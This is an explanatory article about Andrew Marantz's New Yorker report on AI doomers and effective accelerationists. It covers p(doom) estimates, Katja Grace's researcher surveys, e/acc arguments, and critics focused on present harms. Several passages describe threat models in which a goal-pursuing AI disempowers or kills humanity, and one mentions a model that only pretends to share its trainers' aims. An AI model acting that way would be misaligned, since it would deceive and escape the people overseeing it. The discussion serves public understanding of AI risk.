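# Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" (The New Yorker, March 2024)

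## The article, its author and the dispute it reported

Andrew Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024) is a magazine report about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and about their opponents, who want the technology built as fast as possible. The New Yorker published it online on 11 March 2024, according to a press entry from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It ran in the 18 March print issue as "O.K., Doomer", a play on "OK boomer", a younger generation's brush-off to an older one. A "doomer" is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and people often use the word mockingly. The account below relies on what others have published about the article, not on Marantz's own text.

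In *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), a blogger who had read the print version describes the article's subject as a "subculture" of AI researchers, most of them in Berkeley, who argue over whether AI will raise humanity up or wipe it out. The standfirst of the online version presents the same hope and fear, and ends with the question of who will decide our fate.

### Marantz and the Altman investigation

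Marantz joined The New Yorker in 2011 and is one of its staff writers, according to PEN America's *Andrew Marantz*. He studied religion at Brown University. He spent three years around far-right internet trolls for his book *Antisocial* (2019), whose subtitle names both "Online Extremists" and "Techno-Utopians". So by 2024 he had already written at length about a subculture that grew up online and about technologists' faith in what they build.

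In April 2026, two years after "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", Marantz and the investigative reporter Ronan Farrow published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a 16,000-word article about the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The law professor Kate Klonick interviewed both reporters for the site Lawfare (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*) and took up the article's material on possible fraud, safety inside OpenAI, and national security.

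Farrow and Marantz spoke with more than a hundred people close to Altman, and with Altman himself more than a dozen times, they said on The New Yorker's radio program (WNYC Studios, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*). The notes to Crooked Media's podcast episode *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* give the total as "hundreds of interviews", which may include repeat interviews with the same people. The reporters also obtained memos that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then a board member, wrote in 2023 to explain why the board should fire Altman, and notes kept by Dario Amodei, who later left to start the rival company Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some board members took the documents as proof that Altman held humanity's future in his hands and did not deserve that trust.

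The reporters found many smaller acts rather than a single damning one. People inside and outside the company came to feel that Altman told different listeners incompatible things. Some of the examples are trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a ping-pong champion and then playing badly, though Altman says the claim was probably a joke. Other examples concern safety testing and Altman's financial interests. Altman conceded to the reporters that at times he had been too much of a people pleaser and too averse to conflict.

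This kind of reporting has an inherent problem, because people who leave one AI company tend to found or join another, so nearly every well-placed critic is also a competitor. Marantz says in StationLM's transcript of *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026) that he and Farrow tried hard to filter out competitors' grievances. Farrow received close to a dozen unprompted calls relaying ugly claims about Altman's private life. He investigated the claims for months and found no evidence for them.

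Both articles express worry about who ends up in charge of a very powerful technology. The 2024 article was about a community and its quarrel. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, complained that it focused more on the people Marantz had interviewed than on their ideas. The 2026 article examined Altman's conduct by comparing what he had told different groups, using documents where possible. Readers still need to know about the earlier quarrel to understand the later article. Marantz told his podcast host that he would not have given the head of a shoe company this much scrutiny, and that Altman's character matters because AI matters.

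Marantz also said that his view had changed. Before he began reporting on AI in earnest, he assumed that every generation has some fantasy of being the last. Then he looked at the most worried people's arguments and found some he could not immediately refute. He still called the worst scenarios far-fetched, and he wasn't asking everyone to become a doomer. He did not say when his view changed, so these remarks don't show what he thought when he wrote the 2024 article.

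### The people and their terms

On the evening the article appeared, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a link to it, describing it as a feature on AI safety, rationalism and effective altruism (Covarrubias (2024), in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*). All three terms mean something slightly different from what an outsider would guess.

AI safety is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In this dispute, that harm is mostly a catastrophe caused by very capable systems, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Marantz defined AGI on the radio as AI that can do any cognitive task a person can do, from writing emails to discovering drugs and making breakthroughs in physics. Superintelligence means ability well beyond the human level, though people often treat it as the same thing as AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a lesser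 disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

The usual argument that a machine would kill everyone is that it would pursue some goal, people or the things they depend on would be in the way or make useful material, and it would have no particular reason to spare them. An essay in Skeptic quotes the best-known version, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can find another use for your atoms. Altman wrote much the same on his blog in 2015, saying that a superhuman machine need not be evil and would more probably wipe people out in the course of doing something else. Yudkowsky also argues that a machine that thinks far faster than a human being would have won before anybody decided to act.

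The rationalist and effective altruist movements made this argument for years before the public heard it. Rationalists are a subculture that grew around Yudkowsky's writings and the internet forum LessWrong. They try to reason better, often by putting numbers on their beliefs, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of them are especially concerned about extinction because it would prevent all future lives as well as end the present ones. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that effective altruism came from Britain to Silicon Valley, where it found its most loyal audience. Many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents, she writes, so the fear of AI came partly from inside a company building it.

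The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, are on the other side. Their movement began online, and they want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible.

### How the quarrel became national news

The circle of people worried about AI was small, and few outside the field had reason to follow it, but it always had influence. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that the world needed a Manhattan Project for AI. He pitched OpenAI, which started that December, as a nonprofit that would put safety first, unlike the profit-driven Google. Marantz told the radio program that the researchers most able to build advanced AI were also some of the most frightened of it, so Altman recruited them by saying he was as scared as they were. Sutskever joined after turning down an offer of $6 million a year from Google.

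That changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone with a browser could now type a question and get fluent prose back. ChatGPT is far from AGI as Marantz defines it, but people didn't need to think it dangerous in itself to wonder what might come next. That question now felt much less like science fiction, and reporters began to ask it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Thousands of people signed, but no such pause followed. The letter also helped rouse an opposition. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, argues that effective accelerationism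 caught on among technologists who had nothing to do with AI because it pushed back against public distrust of the whole industry, of which fear of AI was only the latest part.

The Center for AI Safety released the second public warning, a much shorter one, on 30 May 2023. The twenty-two-word statement called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, and the signers did not agree on one anyway. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter from inside the rationalist community, was delighted. He noted in *AI #14* that the chief executives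 of all three leading laboratories had signed, that CNN and The New York Times had focused their coverage on extinction, and that this time nobody laughed when the question came up at the White House.

The executives' signatures made the fear hard to dismiss as the hobby of an internet forum, but they also led critics to question the executives' motives. Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) collects several of these objections. In the sharpest, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said that the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Her complaint belongs to AI ethics, the field concerned with harms that AI already causes or is about to cause. Other critics thought that the companies were talking up the danger to look both powerful and responsible.

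Marantz returned to that suspicion in 2026 and concluded that some people close to the technology really do believe it is dangerous. The evidence that they are sincere seems fairly good, since many of them took pay cuts or resigned over that belief, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. Marantz also noticed that people frightened enough to stop building AI drop out of the coverage, so a reporter who covers the companies mostly meets those who are scared but keep building it.

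On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. It could do this because a nonprofit board still controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity, an arrangement that dated from OpenAI's founding, when its founders were concerned about safety. The directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees and investors revolted, and Altman returned five days after he was fired.

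With so little explanation available, people attributed the firing to a quarrel they already knew about. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported on the crisis for The Atlantic that week, and the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*) thought their work strongly supported the theory that the firing came from a deep disagreement inside OpenAI between those who wanted to get products to market and those who wanted to go carefully. On that reading, a dispute from Berkeley group houses and web forums had removed the head of the most famous AI company in the world for most of a week. But in the memos that Farrow and Marantz later obtained, Sutskever's case against Altman was about honesty at least as much as speed, although the two are hard to separate because some of the alleged deceptions were about safety testing. Almost nobody outside the company had seen those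 memos in the winter of 2023, and the simpler explanation persisted.

By January 2024 the dispute had a standard form. Berkman Klein Center's *Two Warring Visions of AI* (2024) summarizes a Prospect essay in which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argued that a power struggle between "doomers" and "accelerationists" would define how AI develops. He granted that both sides sincerely believed they were acting for the good of countless people. Marantz's report on the two groups came out two months later.

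## The people who fear AI catastrophe and the p(doom) question

Published accounts of the article identify only two of the worried people in it, Katja Grace and Paul Crowley. Grace, who researches where AI is heading, lists the article as press coverage of herself or her work, so Marantz may have interviewed her or only cited her research. Covarrubias mentions Crowley. The Center for AI Safety also lists the article as press but doesn't say whom Marantz quoted.

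In *New Yorker article on AI debate*, the blogger Doug Lasken repeats Marantz's figure of a few hundred people who work full time on preventing an AI catastrophe. Some advise governments or companies, and others do technical work on alignment, which means keeping a machine's aims in line with people's. Grace is a useful guide to this group because she has spent years asking whether its central argument is sound, and her surveys are the source of some of the most quoted numbers in the dispute.

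### Katja Grace's doubts about the argument

Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on questions such as when AI will reach particular abilities and whether progress will be gradual or sudden. Those questions are too big to answer directly, so the project breaks them into smaller ones. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she explained that her team had looked into whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was much better than earlier gins, to help judge how often technologies improve in jumps. More than ten years earlier, when she was interested in overseas development, she had met people who feared AI, and she has been trying to check their reasoning ever since.

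Grace splits the usual argument into steps: very capable AI will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and the result would be disastrous. She finds gaps at every step in her essay of counterarguments.

An AI system that books an appointment pursues a goal in a practical sense, since it has to check a calendar, work out what else is going on and perhaps phone someone. But it needn't maximize anything, and the frightening scenarios mostly involve a machine that maximizes something regardless of the consequences. Grace points out that employers don't want that from their staff either. They want people who know their role and leave the rest of the company alone. One of the hosts replied that systems with long-term goals should still eventually prevail, since they would be the ones trying to survive. Grace agreed that this pressure exists but doubted that it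 is the strongest one, because by the same logic most animals we see should have long-term plans, yet we see a lot of cows, which people breed for their taste.

Grace is even more hopeful about what the goals would be. An old worry, which she traces to Yudkowsky, is that human values are fragile. A machine that lacked just one of them, such as a dislike of boredom, might fill the future with the same pleasant moment on repeat. Grace thinks modern systems are unlikely to make that error because they learn from huge numbers of examples, and a system that has learned to draw faces this way doesn't leave out the nose. This is a decent answer to the fear that a machine will misunderstand people, but a weaker answer to another fear Grace describes, that a machine will understand what its trainers want and pretend to want it too.

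She also questions whether a hostile AI would be far enough ahead to overpower people who have AI tools of their own. She still worries about catastrophe, though these doubts lower her estimate of its odds.

Grace had also written an essay urging people to think about slowing AI down, before the open letter of March 2023 made the idea famous. On the podcast she was still working out whether a slowdown would be good and what it should consist of, since delaying the start of a training run is different from delaying a release, which leaves the finished system inside the company. Opponents of a slowdown often say that AI is an arms race, so whoever slows down loses, or that only the most conscientious developers would listen. Grace disputes the arms-race picture in another essay.

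People inside the companies seem to feel the competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

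### What a p(doom) is the probability of

Someone who finds each step of the argument plausible but not certain ends up with a probability of catastrophe, called their p(doom). These figures often measure different things, even though people trade them as if they were equivalent. To compare two of them, a listener has to know what each speaker counts as doom, by what date, and whether the speaker assumes that people will build smarter-than-human AI.

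In Lasken's summary, p(doom) is the probability that AI, if it becomes smarter than people, kills everyone, whether on purpose or by accident. This definition includes no date. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives two others. The narrower one is the probability of human extinction after people lose control of a superintelligence, and the broader one is the probability of any "existentially catastrophic" result of AI. Only the broader one would count a future in which everyone survives but machines run the world permanently.

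Recent public warnings also differ in outcome, time frame and probability. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but his quoted figure has no deadline, which makes it a milder forecast than Hubinger's. Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, warned of loss of control rather than extinction and gave no number, describing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

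The assumption about whether anyone builds the thing is the easiest to miss, and it changes the arithmetic. Say a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that people ever build smarter-than-human AI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Then:

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) = 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds smarter-than-human AI, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. Counting only catastrophes caused by such AI, the researcher can truthfully give a p(doom) of 10%, assuming the AI is built, or 8% overall. If the question sets a deadline by which the researcher gives only a 50% chance that the AI exists, the same beliefs lead to an overall answer of 5%, or lower if the catastrophe would take a while to arrive.

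The gap is much wider with other beliefs. Someone might give smarter-than-human AI only a 20% chance of ever existing, but think it would be 90% likely to end in disaster if it did. That person could give their p(doom) as 90% if such AI is built, which makes them sound like a doomer, or as 18% overall, which sounds fairly moderate.

This is a reason to be careful with the lists of famous people's p(doom) estimates that circulate online. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% for Yudkowsky, above 80% for Hendrycks, 20% for Bengio, 10–25% for Amodei and 10–20% for Hinton. It warns that many of these people name no time frame and mean different things by doom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50% for Hinton. Without the date and wording behind each figure, nobody can tell whether he changed his mind or answered two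 different questions.

Lasken's own account shows another confusion. He writes that a common answer to "What's your p(doom)?" is the moment when AI reaches AGI. But that answer describes someone's timelines, their estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability. A person can expect AGI in three years and think it will be wonderful, as many effective accelerationists hope, or expect it in sixty years and think it will kill everyone. Treating the arrival of AGI as doom also assumes a 100% chance of catastrophe if people build it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

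### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Two months before Marantz's article came out, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offering $50 for taking part, and 15% replied. The 2,778 respondents had all published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues.

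The researchers asked about catastrophe in several ways and assigned some of the wordings at random to see how much the wording mattered. Three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

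| What respondents estimated | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

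The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast a year earlier. When respondents were asked instead when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years is hard to defend, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains it. The answers also depended on whether respondents had to name a year for a given probability or a probability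 for a given year. The first method put the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second 34 years away.

These answers are now dated. AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave the earliest date, 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037.

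Opinion on the speed of AI progress may have shifted as well. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The 2023 survey didn't offer stopping as a choice, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large.

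Newer p(doom) figures depend heavily on who is answering. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard averaged 50.5% on a version of Grace's question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI extinction risk, so they were not a random sample.

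### Whether the numbers are worth having

Grace's survey has a milder version of the same problem if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she responds that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. So activists probably didn't produce the headline figure. But this finding is also a bit awkward for the survey, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as everyone else.

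Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from a doomer's perspective. Some questions did ask respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, but the extinction questions did not. The long-run question included that assumption and produced the lowest mean in the table, at 9%. This is odd, because if catastrophe mostly depends on very capable AI, assuming such AI exists should raise the figure. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes may have lowered it.

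The same table contains a worse inconsistency. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so ruin from loss of control can't be more likely than ruin from AI in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered each version, so the contradiction is in the group's answers as a whole, not in any one person's.

This is the best evidence for the complaint that p(doom) presents a guess as a measurement. An experiment that Grace and colleagues cite adds support. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave the lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replies that she knows of only one case of this effect, and that someone who means a tiny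 fraction of a percent would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. That last point is weaker than it looks, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Nobody has a track record to check either, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts can't have one for predicting AGI.

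Grace does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. She argues that governments already rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide to regulate it or leave it alone, so it is better to make those guesses public. The survey also disproved the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the true median is 5% or 10%. She also acknowledges that respondents may have been picturing permanent disempowerment more than literal extinction, which makes the many headlines about a "5% chance" of human extinction misleading.

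The numbers can also show where people disagree. In one forecasting exercise, AI-risk skeptics and people concerned about the risk were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. When they were asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the skeptics also thought AI could do serious harm. Much of the disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong and how badly, which would have been hard to see if each side had only said whether it was worried.

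Interviews are another way to learn what researchers think about AI risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the big AI companies. But verbal descriptions of risk can be vague. Christiano's "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%, which call for quite different responses. A p(doom) with a stated outcome, date and assumptions at least rules out one of them. The difference between 8% and 10% is far smaller than the error in anyone's guess, but the median researcher's 5% and Yudkowsky's 95% reflect a real disagreement that rewording the question is unlikely to resolve.

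## The effective accelerationists and the division into two camps

Effective accelerationists object less to any particular p(doom) than to letting fear guide technology at all. Their movement began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in what he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google physicist. The New Atlantis names a second pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, and lists some of the technology figures who took an interest, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up program Y Combinator. Some supporters put "e/acc" after their names online. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, and its members call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

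### The argument from physics

Jezos and Bayeslord set out their theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They draw on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to take energy from its surroundings, and conclude that the universe favors whatever captures and consumes more usable energy. Living things do this and reproduce, and intelligence helps them find more resources. They regard companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence because it keeps moving resources toward whatever helps civilization grow.

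The founders conclude that governments should leave this process alone. They argue that regulators use crude models of a system too chaotic for anyone to predict, and suppress variety to make the system easier to control. Jezos and Bayeslord cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more among its members. They therefore think the market should be free to try everything when a new technology appears.

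Effective accelerationists do not insist that humans stay in charge of the result, or even that humans survive. They write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence will have to move beyond living bodies to spread to the stars. They call this following the "will of the universe".

A reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil, then spends the appointment on the chemistry of nitrogen. The reader's point is that the existence of a natural tendency doesn't mean people ought to help it along, and nothing in the *Notes* really answers it.

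The argument about variety is more serious. Markets improve when bad ideas fail, which is a good reason to let many companies try many products. But if one failed experiment could kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, and trying more experiments would make that failure more likely. An accelerationist therefore needs a separate reason to think that AI can't cause extinction.

### Toasters and the cost of delay

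In June 2023, Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Because AI has no goals, he wrote, the idea that it will decide to kill anyone is a "category error".

A machine can pursue a goal in the practical sense without being alive, as Katja Grace's appointment-booking program does, so Andreessen is too quick to claim that AI will never have goals. He also asked the worried side what its testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that danger was near. Those are fair questions, but he offered no test of his own claim.

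Andreessen's toaster comparison also conflicts with the movement's founding text. Jezos and Bayeslord think that enough scale will produce consciousness, and they look forward to machines carrying it beyond Earth. Andreessen thinks there is nothing to fear because machines will never be conscious. All three want much the same policy, for nearly opposite reasons. According to The New Atlantis, the founders are also less reckless than their slogans suggest. Both have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord called "reliability engineering".

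In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which named Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as a formal version of what technology executives and e/acc posters already believed. The manifesto's most quoted claim, which Fortune (2023) reported, is that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

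Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen had a powerful point about the lives AI could save but spoiled it by listing enemy ideas, including "existential risk" and "sustainability". A second Fortune article raised the question of the lives AI might end.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on that question. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion:

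60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075

On these assumptions, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% could easily believe that an extra year of safety work would lower the risk by that much, but someone who puts the risk at zero or thinks the year would be wasted could not. So the charge of murder can persuade only people who already agree with Andreessen about the danger.

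### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's other main argument is that large AI companies gain from the fear of AI. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, explains his comparison with Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was ruining the country, while bootleggers welcomed a ban because they sold illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, the sincere doomers are the Baptists and the large AI companies are the bootleggers, who want a "government-protected cartel" with so many lawyers and compliance checklists that no start-up can afford to compete. He thought these companies were also lobbying against open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

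He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, as a precedent. He says that reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the process and are now much bigger. He expects AI regulation to go the same way even if the Baptists are right about the danger.

He then extends the idea to almost everyone. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too, and that "AI risk" has become a cult. By that standard he isn't disinterested either, since he is a venture capitalist with money in technology start-ups and in 2023 also sat on Meta's board.

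On the safety side, Zvi Mowshowitz grants part of the argument, calling the claim that regulation favors big players "typically very true" but "bizarrely applied" to AI (*AI #132 Part 2*). The lobbying record partly supports both sides. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*) agree with Andreessen that the rules Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were requesting would cost a lot to follow and would probably protect the leading companies. But they also report that American tech giants pleaded with European lawmakers to exempt general-purpose AI from the tightest rules. This suggests that the companies wanted rules they could tolerate rather than heavy regulation to keep out competitors.

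None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer too.

### Dan Turkel's letter

Published accounts of Marantz's article say far less about the accelerationists than about the people who fear AI. They describe the movement as the opposing side, but they don't identify any of its members as people he portrayed or report which of its arguments he presented, so readers can't judge from these accounts whether he treated it fairly.

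Readers describe the article as a contest between doomers and accelerationists. One of them, Dan Turkel, objected to that framing in a letter in The New Yorker's 8 April 2024 issue. He argued that the two groups do not speak for the AI industry and that the article had left out the AI ethicists who work on current harms.

His examples were fairness metrics, predictive policing and school-dropout warnings, which people can work on without having a view about superintelligence. A fairness metric is a numerical check on whether a system treats groups of people differently. For example, a school might use software to predict which students are likely to drop out. If the software wrongly flags 10 of 100 students who would have graduated from one neighborhood, and 30 of 100 from another, its false-alarm rates are 10% and 30%, and somebody should find out why. Predictive policing software uses past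 records to forecast where crime will happen. If the police made more arrests in a district partly because they patrolled it more, the software may keep sending them back.

In a post accompanying the letter, Turkel conceded that Marantz does mention people outside both camps. His complaint is therefore that Marantz gave them too little space, which is milder than it appears from the letter alone.

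Molly White had made a similar argument in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* in November 2023, after the crisis at OpenAI. White argues that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume extremely powerful AI will arrive soon. If AI might turn everyone into paperclips tomorrow, or cure every disease, underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' lost rights seem minor. White also thinks either philosophy can justify nearly anything its followers already wanted to do, which often includes getting rich.

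### Other ways to divide the field

Schneier and Sanders had already proposed a division that includes Turkel's ethicists. They call the people who fear extinction "doomsayers" and the people who work on present harms "reformers". A third group, the "warriors", talks about competition with China and national security, some out of real concern and some for the money. This division covers much more of the politics of AI than the one between doomers and accelerationists, because governments care more about China than about accelerationist ideas of the will of the universe.

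Schneier and Sanders's grouping has its own problems. It gives the accelerationists no group and puts the nearest thing to one of their slogans, the investor Reid Hoffman's call to accelerate technology, among the warriors. It also puts Altman there, although he had signed the statement on extinction risk a few months earlier. Schneier and Sanders describe the doomsayers as preoccupied with the far future, but the first commenter under their essay, who signed as Medo, replied that many forecasters now expected human-level AI within ten years, which made the danger urgent even for people with no special interest in distant generations. That reply still holds up, since the recent warnings from Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano are about the next decade or sooner.

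*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) later plotted people on two axes instead of sorting them by what they fear. One axis is how seriously they take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of organizations.

People who believe in AI's power but disregard the bottlenecks are "technological determinists". They include many AI chief executives and, according to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the development of AI's abilities as the main way to keep society safe. People with the opposite view treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously.

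In their example from medicine, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A skeptic answers that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the skeptic is right about the trials but fails to ask the useful question, which is whether testing can be made faster.

A doomer and an accelerationist could be close together on this chart. Two of its designers had made nearly the same point in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species. The accelerationists don't fit perfectly, however, because they wouldn't spend so much energy fighting regulation if they thought it couldn't hold technology back.

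The chart also hides an important disagreement between doomers and accelerationists. They may agree that AI will transform everything, but they disagree about whether anyone will survive it, which most people would find the more interesting question.

### The present-harms objection in 2026

Turkel's complaint has grown louder since 2024, and its target has changed. In September 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined public calls to slow AI down. Lennard (2026) replied in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that talk of extinction is a very convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. Her main examples are data centers and the use of AI in war. She declines to guess whether the executives are sincere, because the talk helps them either way. She also sees theology in the story of a coming threshold that leads to destruction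 or salvation. Andreessen had called AI risk an apocalypse cult three years earlier, but Lennard's criticism also applies to him, since he is one of the people promising salvation.

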